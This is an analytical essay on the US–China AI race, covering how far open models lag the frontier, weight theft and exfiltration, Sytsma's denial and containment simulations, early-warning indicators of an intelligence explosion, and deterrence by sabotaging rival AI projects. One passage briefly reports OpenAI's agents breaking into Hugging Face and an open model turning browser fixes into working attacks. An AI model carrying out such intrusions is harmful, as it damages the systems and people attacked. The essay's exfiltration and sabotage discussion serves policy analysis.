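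DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s in about two months. Nvidia had designed the H800 for China as a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of California's threshold for frontier models and less than a sixth of Epoch's estimate for the original GPT-4, which V3 outscored. An updated R1 in May 2025 scored about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then three months old, with roughly an eighth of the estimated training compute. None of these figures includes the experiments before the final training.

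Two thousand chips are enough to train a good model once, but an economy that runs on AI needs millions. Sytsma therefore leaves open whether R1 was a sign that the race tends towards balance or only a temporary obstacle on one path to dominance. In the RAND model, a leader that kept seven times the hardware could still be seven times as rich per head, even if copying closed the technology gap.

### Counting the lag in months

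Most estimates compare open models with proprietary ones because outsiders can test both. The best open models are Chinese, so these estimates also roughly measure China's lag, although Chinese laboratories may have better models they haven't released.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open model lagged the world's best model by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the world's best model was not clearly better. To test this, it recalculated the scores from many random samples of the results and counted the open model as level if it won in at least 5 percent of them. If the open model must have the higher central score, the lag is six months.

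Raschka instead measures an open model's lag from the day a proprietary model first reached the same score. Suppose one proprietary model reaches a score in January, a better one appears in March, and an open model matches the first one in April. The open model is three months behind by Raschka's method and one month behind by Epoch AI's.

Open models' lag behind the frontier grows by a day every day until the next open release. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind on December 3. If open developers released a model 64 days behind the frontier every four months, their average lag would be about four months.

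Government testers have made their own comparisons. CAISI, the American testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on benchmarks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models on hacking tasks.

| Date | Source | Test | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | CAISI | Several abilities, DeepSeek V4 Pro only | About 8 months |
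| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General index | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro only | 93 days |

*How far behind are open models?* finds that open models lag proprietary ones by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The lag is shorter on public benchmarks probably because developers of open models tune them more aggressively to those tests. Open models may also lag further on long tasks. On AISI's short hacking tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched proprietary models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model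 almost seven months older.

Nobody has shown a clear trend in the size of the lead. Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four, while AISI's range fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 might have eliminated a supposed American lead of six to twelve months. By late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of a crackdown on distillation.

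All these figures compare public releases. Anthropic used Mythos internally for four months before releasing it, so a rival that matched it three months after release would have been seven months behind.

### Spinning machines, chips and bombs

Earlier technological leads lasted years or decades.

| Lead | How long it lasted | Why AI may differ |
|---|---|---|
| British textile machinery | About 20 years until a successful American copy of water-powered spinning in 1790, and about a century more until American industry was larger | A copied machine needed skilled builders, whereas a copied model works at once |
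| American semiconductors | Nearly three decades from the first integrated circuits to Japan's lead in chip sales in 1986, which American firms later reversed | Japan had to master a difficult manufacturing process |
| American nuclear weapons | Four years, from 1945 to the Soviet test of 1949 | An old bomb still deters, but an old AI model soon falls behind |

Britain tried to stop both machines and skilled workers from leaving, but Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English mill, took the know-how to Rhode Island. The nuclear case is closer to AI in one respect, because the Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium after stealing bomb designs, much as a country that steals model weights still needs chips.

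Schneider and Mittelsteadt make a similar distinction between software, which is easy to learn from, and precision manufacturing, in which China struggled even with blueprints. That distinction has held up better than they expected. They thought China was perhaps a year or two from making chips roughly competitive with Nvidia's, but three years later Huawei produces less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, while Chinese models are months behind.

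### Copying during an intelligence explosion

If the leader speeds up, a follower that stays the same number of days behind will trail by a growing amount of progress. At the tenfold pace that Chan and colleagues consider possible, a follower 93 days behind would be missing two and a half years of progress at today's rate.

A simple model shows what has to happen for the gap to stay small. Let the gap be the logarithm of the leader's advantage in effective compute, *g* the leader's yearly progress and *c* the rate at which the follower closes the gap by copying:

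```
yearly change in the gap = g − c × gap
```

The gap stops growing when it reaches *g* / *c*, which leaves the follower 1 / *c* years behind. A four-month lag implies a *c* of 3. Sytsma's fastest copying rate, 0.30, would leave the follower more than three years behind. These figures aren't fully comparable, because Sytsma's rate covers technology throughout an economy and the measured lag also reflects the follower's own research. But AI models clearly spread much faster than the RAND model assumes for technology as a whole.

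| Pace of the leader | Copying rate | Follower's eventual lag | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute grows tenfold a year | 3 | 4 months | About 2.2-fold |
| Ten times that pace | 3 | 4 months | About 2,000-fold |
| Ten times that pace | 30 | 12 days | About 2.2-fold |

If the copying rate stayed the same, the gap would take about a year to approach its full size. The main question is therefore whether copying can speed up as much as research. The follower's own AI could help it reconstruct the leader's methods, but recruits would still need time to change jobs and models would still need time to train. Distillation can begin only once the leader offers access, and during an intelligence explosion the leader could keep its best models to itself. Publication and hiring would probably be too slow to keep pace with the leader's research.

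Theft could close the gap quickly, but a single theft would close it only briefly. With the leader progressing at ten times today's pace, the stolen model would fall a year behind, by today's standards, in five weeks. The thief could also use the model for research, but with a seventh of the leader's chips, it would need 35 weeks to make the same progress if research speed is proportional to computing power, or 13 weeks if it rises with the square root. To stay level, the thief would need continuous access, for example through an insider.

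A single theft could still be enough if the stolen model can design a weapon or break into a power grid, because that danger remains even when the leader has a newer model. Theft would also matter more if the leader's software were approaching its limits, since the stolen copy would stay nearly as good as the leader's newer models.

### Guarding the weights

Security is the most direct response to theft. According to Society Speaks' *Social Risk-Weighted Scoring to Improve Medicare Advantage Star Ratings*, a digest of RAND's work, RAND has proposed Security Level 3, a set of 262 controls to protect model weights from organised cybercriminals and insiders, which developers could put in place within six to twelve months. But the most serious theft threat to a national lead comes from foreign intelligence services. Schneider and Mittelsteadt quote Amodei conceding that a state would succeed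 if stealing Anthropic's weights were its top priority. Anthropic has had three years to improve its security since then, but a developer that waits for an intelligence explosion before starting on even the RAND controls would probably finish too late.

A developer can also limit how fast data leaves its servers. At one megabit a second, a terabyte takes about three months to transfer. Such a limit suits a model that only the company's researchers use. It is harder to impose on a model with millions of customers. OpenAI's estimated capacity of ten trillion tokens a day comes to about 40 terabytes of text, and a thief could try to hide the model file in that traffic.

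Better AI will help attackers as well as defenders. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Tighter security could also push rivals toward more drastic action. Chan and colleagues warn that a rival who fears a decisive lead might threaten or take pre-emptive action, and a rival who can no longer steal has fewer mild options.

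### Publication, outputs and open release

A company can stop publishing its methods immediately, but the papers already in circulation remain available. Secrecy also keeps new methods from universities and smaller companies in the leading country, and it gives Chinese developers a reason to stop publishing discoveries that Americans now use.

Limits on distillation can work within days, because the leading company controls access to its model. It can check customers' identities, hide the model's reasoning and close accounts that send suspiciously systematic questions. But a determined copyist can spread the questions over many accounts. The surest protection is for the company to keep its best model off the market, but it then loses income and whatever it would have learned from users.

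Open release is different because nobody can reverse it. AISI points out that users can remove an open model's safeguards, and that its developer can't monitor private copies or withdraw them. Open models' current lag gives defenders some months to prepare before today's most advanced hacking abilities become available without safeguards. A government could lengthen that period by making developers wait before they release weights. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework reportedly doesn't cover open models. But the article also reports that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks such systems can stop many more attacks.

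An American ban on open release would do little to hold China back. On December 3, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, while China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. China has more influence over how far open models lag. If its developers stopped releasing weights, the lag would roughly double to six months, for American businesses as well as criminals.

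Every measure that slows diffusion keeps dangerous systems from spreading and also preserves the leader's advantage. Followers have good reason to suspect that the leader is protecting its advantage, and Chan and colleagues note that diffusion could help preserve checks on power. The leader can partly separate these effects by guarding the weights while selling other countries access to the model with its safeguards in place. Those countries would get much of the economic benefit without a file that anyone could misuse, but the leader could still cut them off.

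## Acting early, acting hard and choosing the right lever

A follower that can't copy the leader quickly enough can try to slow the leader down. Sytsma simulates two ways of doing this, both starting only once the leader is five times as rich per head. The test covers only runs that would otherwise reach a hundredfold gap within twenty years.

### Denial and containment

In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and obstructs the growth of its data centres. The medium version cuts learning from deployment (β) and reinvestment of income in hardware (μ) by 20 percent each and tightens the hardware limit (τ) by 40 percent. It also lowers technology feedback (λ_x) by 0.04 and hardware feedback (λ_h) by 0.02.

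In "ecosystem containment", the follower limits the spread of the leader's products through technical standards, procurement rules and lists of trusted vendors, but leaves the leader's laboratories alone. The medium version cuts β by 10 percent and the effect of better technology on deployment (ρ) by 20 percent, and lowers deployment feedback (λ_z) by 0.02. For both responses, the changes are half as large in the weak version as in the medium one, and one and a half times as large in the strong version.

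| Response | Explosion runs that avoid a hundredfold gap | Average delay in the rest | Other runs that avoid it | Average delay in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 0.4 years | 30.1% | 2.6 years |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 0.9 years | 67.5% | 4.9 years |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 1.3 years | 92.8% | 6.9 years |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 0.0 years | 9.6% | 0.4 years |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 0.0 years | 14.5% | 0.8 years |
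| Strong containment | 0.8% | 0.1 years | 19.3% | 1.3 years |

Nearly all the runs without an explosion depend on the hardware loop, and denial weakens every link in it. Containment does little because ρ and λ_z no longer affect the loop once hardware limits deployment, so containment acts only through its small cut in β.

The table compares the earlier example of a fast hardware loop (β = 0.9, μ = 0.1, λ_x = −0.14 and λ_h = −0.2) with an explosion in which λ_x is 0.3 and the other loops add nothing.

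| Time from a fivefold to a hundredfold gap | Hardware loop | Explosion |
|---|---|---|
| No response | 5.8 years | 3.5 years |
| Medium containment | 6.4 years | 3.5 years |
| Medium denial | 13 years | 4.0 years |
| Strong denial | 34 years | 4.4 years |

### A small lever against an explosion

The results against an explosion are poor largely because Sytsma assumed that denial has a small effect. Denial lowers λ_x by 0.02, 0.04 or 0.06, while explosion runs have values of up to 0.50. If those values are spread evenly, denial turns only 4, 8 or 12 percent of them negative. The shares of runs that avoid a hundredfold gap are almost the same, at 3, 6 and 12 percent. The simulations therefore show that a small reduction in feedback rarely stops an explosion, but they don't show that an explosion can't be stopped.

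Sytsma did not simulate a halt to automated research. If a halt reduced λ_x from 0.3 to −0.14, the drop would be about seven times as large as under strong denial, and the technology gap would start to close unless another feedback loop sustained it. A follower can't order such a halt, but the leader could, or the two could agree on one. Sytsma also did not simulate faster copying. Because copying offsets self-improvement in λ_x, raising the copying rate from 0.14 to 0.30 would lower λ_x by 0.16, almost three times as much as strong denial.

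The better results in the other runs are also somewhat uncertain. They come from only about 80 runs, so the 67.5 percent for medium denial has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The average delay of 6.9 years under strong denial comes from about six runs.

A run also counts as a success if it fails to reach a hundredfold gap by year 20. Without a response, the median run without an explosion reaches that gap after 14.5 years, so delaying it by five and a half years would be enough. Under weak containment, 9.6 percent of these runs avoided a hundredfold gap, but none ended below fiftyfold. Under medium denial, 60 percent ended below fiftyfold, and under strong denial 86 percent did, though some of those gaps may still have been growing.

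Finally, in the model, the responses don't hurt the follower, and the leader doesn't retaliate or look for other suppliers. In practice, denial would probably work less well and hurt the follower too.

### How early is early enough?

Sytsma concludes that a weaker policy adopted earlier works better than a stronger one adopted later, because lowering the feedback rate has more effect the longer the policy operates. By the time the leader is five times as rich, much of the growth towards a hundredfold gap has already happened.

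An early policy can be weaker than a later one and still cause a longer delay, but how much weaker depends on the parameter values. With λ_x at 0.3 and no other loops, a twofold gap takes 6.3 years to become hundredfold. Weak denial from the start extends that to 6.8 years and medium denial to 7.3, while strong denial that starts once the gap is fivefold extends it to 7.2. In this simple case, the early measure causes the longer delay only if it is at least about 61 percent as strong as the later one.

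Sytsma's own curves also qualify the rule. In runs without an explosion, a follower capable of strong denial can wait for some time, because strong denial works about equally well over a range of early starting points. Weaker denial loses effect as the follower waits. In explosion runs, strong denial prevents a hundredfold gap about 25 percent of the time if it starts early, and that share falls quickly with delay. Since strong denial turns only about 12 percent of possible λ_x values negative, the gap would probably still reach a hundredfold after year 20 in many of the runs counted as successes.

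### Two years or ten

The time available after the fivefold mark depends on the feedback rate. On the logarithmic scale, fivefold is 1.61 and hundredfold is 4.61, so the gap has to grow by a factor of 2.86:

```
years from fivefold to hundredfold = ln(2.86) / feedback rate = 1.05 / feedback rate
```

| Feedback rate | From a fivefold gap | From a twofold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 years | 3.8 years |
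| 0.3 | 3.5 years | 6.3 years |
| 0.1 | 10.5 years | 18.9 years |

If the other loops add to the feedback, the window is shorter.

Governments can do some things within two years. The American order to withdraw two Anthropic models took effect almost at once, and the November rule on chip rental gave data centres 90 days to comply. Laws usually take longer, because a legislature has to write and pass a bill first. After signing, California's law took about three months to take effect, and Illinois's audits will take about a year and a half to begin. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its rules for general-purpose models didn't apply until August 2025.

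Treaties take even longer when the parties distrust each other. The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating limits on intermediate-range missiles in 1981, and their treaty took effect in 1988. New START, a later agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, took effect a little under two years after talks began, but by then the Americans and Russians had decades of experience with inspections.

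Suppose a government needs 18 months to respond after noticing a fivefold gap. When its policy starts, the gap will be about 6.5-fold at a feedback rate of 0.1 and thirtyfold at 0.5. Some policies, such as a ban on chip sales, then need another year or more to take full effect.

### What would be visible in time

The income gap between countries is a poor warning sign. In 2024, American income per head was already more than six times China's at market exchange rates, for reasons unrelated to AI. A government would have to watch how the ratio changed, and even a large change could be temporary. In Sytsma's model, a two-year head start can make the leader more than seven times as rich even if the lead later fades.

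Watching the feedback loops themselves would be better. Sytsma suggests tracking how fast deployment grows, how much income goes into hardware and how much AI learns from use. These measures are more useful for detecting the two slower loops than for detecting an intelligence explosion.

| Mechanism | Sign that it is getting stronger | Other possible cause | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
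| Intelligence explosion | Software improves faster without a matching rise in staff or chips | A single technical advance | Little, if the company keeps its best models to itself |
| Deployment feedback | Products with more users improve faster than equally well-funded rivals | Better staff or methods | Products and sales, but not the training data |
| Hardware advantage | AI income pays for a growing stock of chips and power | Borrowing against income that may never come | Construction, electricity use and company accounts |

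A software explosion is the fastest mechanism and the hardest to detect. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes tracking Chinese progress through the electricity use of data centres, among other things. That would help to detect a hardware build-up, but a software explosion happens on a fixed stock of chips, so electricity use might hardly change.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that could fill this gap, including how a company divides its computing power between uses, what share of its research budget goes to capital rather than staff, how many researchers it employs and how they spend their time. No single measure is enough, because each can change for several reasons. The capital share, for example, would rise if AI replaced researchers, but also if the company bought more chips. If software progress sped up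 and AI did more of the research while computing power stayed flat, an intelligence explosion would be a much more likely explanation.

Outsiders can estimate headcounts and how computing power is divided from public sources. For more sensitive measures, Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect confidential reports and perhaps publish industry-wide totals. But an industry average could hide one company's rapid progress. If one of five equally large companies made progress four times as fast and the others didn't change, the average would rise by only 60 percent. A foreign government would see even less, unless the leader shared the data or its own spies obtained them.

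### False alarms and wrong diagnoses

A government that waits for certainty may act too late, but if it acts on a false alarm, it can start the race it was trying to prevent. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven their incautious work on the bomb. Western observers have also overestimated Chinese AI progress.

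Even a fairly good alarm would often be wrong if takeoffs are rare. Suppose a takeoff has a 5 percent chance of happening in any year, and an indicator detects 80 percent of takeoffs but also goes off in 10 percent of years without one. Only about 30 percent of its alarms would be real. If the government waited until two such independent indicators agreed, about 77 percent of alarms would be real, but it would miss 36 percent of takeoffs instead of 20 percent. One alarm might therefore justify inspections or more reporting, while an attack on the leader's economy would need much better evidence.

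Sytsma's test can't show how often a follower would act unnecessarily, because it leaves out every run in which the gap would have stayed below a hundredfold.

Sytsma also argues that identifying the mechanism is as important as acting early. The simulations don't support this for the two responses tested. Even weak denial does better than strong containment in both groups of runs, so a follower that cared only about the gap would always choose denial. Identifying the mechanism matters when the follower also considers retaliation, which denial is more likely to provoke, or when it has other options, such as an agreement to halt automated research.

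A follower that mistook a fast explosion for a hardware lead would lose time, because at a feedback rate of 0.5, strong denial would delay a hundredfold gap by only about three months. A follower that made the opposite mistake might use up its diplomatic influence on research limits while the leader kept reinvesting its income in data centres.

### Measures that wait for a trigger

Governments can make waiting less risky by preparing measures now and using them only if the evidence gets stronger. Chan and colleagues recommend this approach because an intelligence explosion would move faster than ordinary policymaking. They want emergency plans, war games and ways to use AI safely in government so that officials can respond faster. They also warn that legal and physical safeguards "can take years to establish".

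A legislature could, for example, give a regulator the power to pause automated research when two agreed indicators pass a threshold. The legislature could also decide in advance who checks the indicators, how companies can appeal and when the power expires. If this cut the response time from 18 months to one month, a fivefold gap would grow to only about 5.4-fold before the policy began, even at a feedback rate of 0.5.

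A government can keep legal powers in reserve, but new chip factories and controls on chipmaking machines take years to have much effect. A follower that thinks it may need these slower measures has to start on early evidence and accept that some of the money may be wasted.

Political leaders could also ignore a trigger, and companies could game it by choosing whichever measurement method kept them below the threshold. The law would have to specify the method in advance and let inspectors change it if companies learned to manipulate it.

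Without such preparation, a government may improvise. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants' advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures. Settling the procedures beforehand would leave fewer decisions to people who are frightened and in a hurry.

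### Deterrence by sabotage

A follower that can't negotiate a halt could threaten to impose one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. Hendrycks and his coauthors hope the threat will deter states from trying.

The argument depends on three assumptions: that sole control of superintelligence would let a state dominate its rivals, that the rivals could detect an attempt to gain such control in time, and that they could stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend these assumptions in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that a state can't rely on a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully, and that in most projections fully automated research would take months to years to produce it. Large data centres are hard to hide or put underground,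 many laboratories have weak security, and powerful states could block the supply of chips.

Sabotage could start with covert interference in training and escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The follower doesn't need to be nearly as rich or technically advanced as the leader to carry it out. Hendrycks and Khoja mention that Russia, whose domestic AI programme is weak, might even prefer preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their models.

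The usefulness of sabotage depends on how far the saboteur is behind the leader. If an attack stops the leader for three months, a follower three months behind can catch up, but one three years behind only delays the leader briefly and would have to attack again and again.

### Detecting the takeoff in time

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists seven conditions for deterrence and finds problems with most of them. For instance, the rival has to cross a line that others can see, and the threatened harm has to outweigh the prize. Fully automated research is a poor line because AI takes over research gradually and no single step clearly justifies an attack. By the time automation is complete, there may be little time left to respond.

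Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state must be able to detect violations before it can credibly threaten to punish them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without an exact threshold for retaliation. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested them by shutting down the power grid.

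That comparison is only partly convincing, because vague lines work better when people can recognise a violation after it happens. Everyone would notice a nationwide blackout, but a rival could misread a new training run or a burst of hiring.

### Would a threat be enough?

Sabotage might only delay a project, because developers can restart training from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. MIRI's analysis also describes war games in which the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the work but never stopped it.

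In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a further problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply. A state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. If sabotage is the only penalty for racing, then racing looks better than giving up whenever the sabotage might fail. The saboteur can raise the penalty by threatening other targets, but that also makes war more likely.

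Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even if the rival continued. The rival would have to spend money on protecting its data centres instead of on research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable case for causing delay, but a much weaker one for a stable balance.

Stronger defences could make the balance between rival states more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles would remain. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that stability requires each side to have enough ability to observe and sabotage the other, and that states could deliberately increase both abilities. But a company that leaves itself open to sabotage by a foreign government may also be easier for criminals to steal from.

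Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. If each side expected an attack but didn't know when it would come, the result could be what Mazarr and two RAND colleagues called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a race for superintelligence creates this danger with or without their proposal, which would at least add communication and a graduated series of milder responses. They are right that states don't need a doctrine to consider sabotage, but a public one could make other countries more willing to treat an ambiguous advance as grounds for attack.

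### Reasons not to strike

Whether the follower needs to attack depends on what it expects to lose. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one state could get far enough ahead, since American and Chinese capabilities are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated research could turn those months into an overwhelming lead.

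In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons, because the attack would be too complex to test and the defender could use decoys and other countermeasures. If so, even a trailing country with a hundredth of the leading country's income could deter an invasion and would have less reason to attack first. Karl Mueller warns that political leaders act on what they believe, so a false belief that the leading country is about to disarm them could be enough to start a war.

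Sarah Kreps thinks the long, ambiguous period before AGI is especially dangerous and that a faster, more transparent race might shorten it. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger because it encourages developers to neglect safety. Transparency would help a follower detect an intelligence explosion, but speed would leave it less time to check whether an alarm was real.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while improving their intelligence gathering and making their infrastructure harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it. These approaches reduce the damage from a false alarm, because a country that can absorb a surprise has less need to strike first. They do less about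 a widening economic gap. The promise of restraint would be hardest to keep if Mazarr is wrong to expect superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly.

MIRI would move the line much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could then see a violation sooner and have more time to respond without force. But the threat would also cover computing power used by hospitals and businesses, and both countries would have to give up some of AI's benefits long before anyone knew whether an intelligence explosion was coming.
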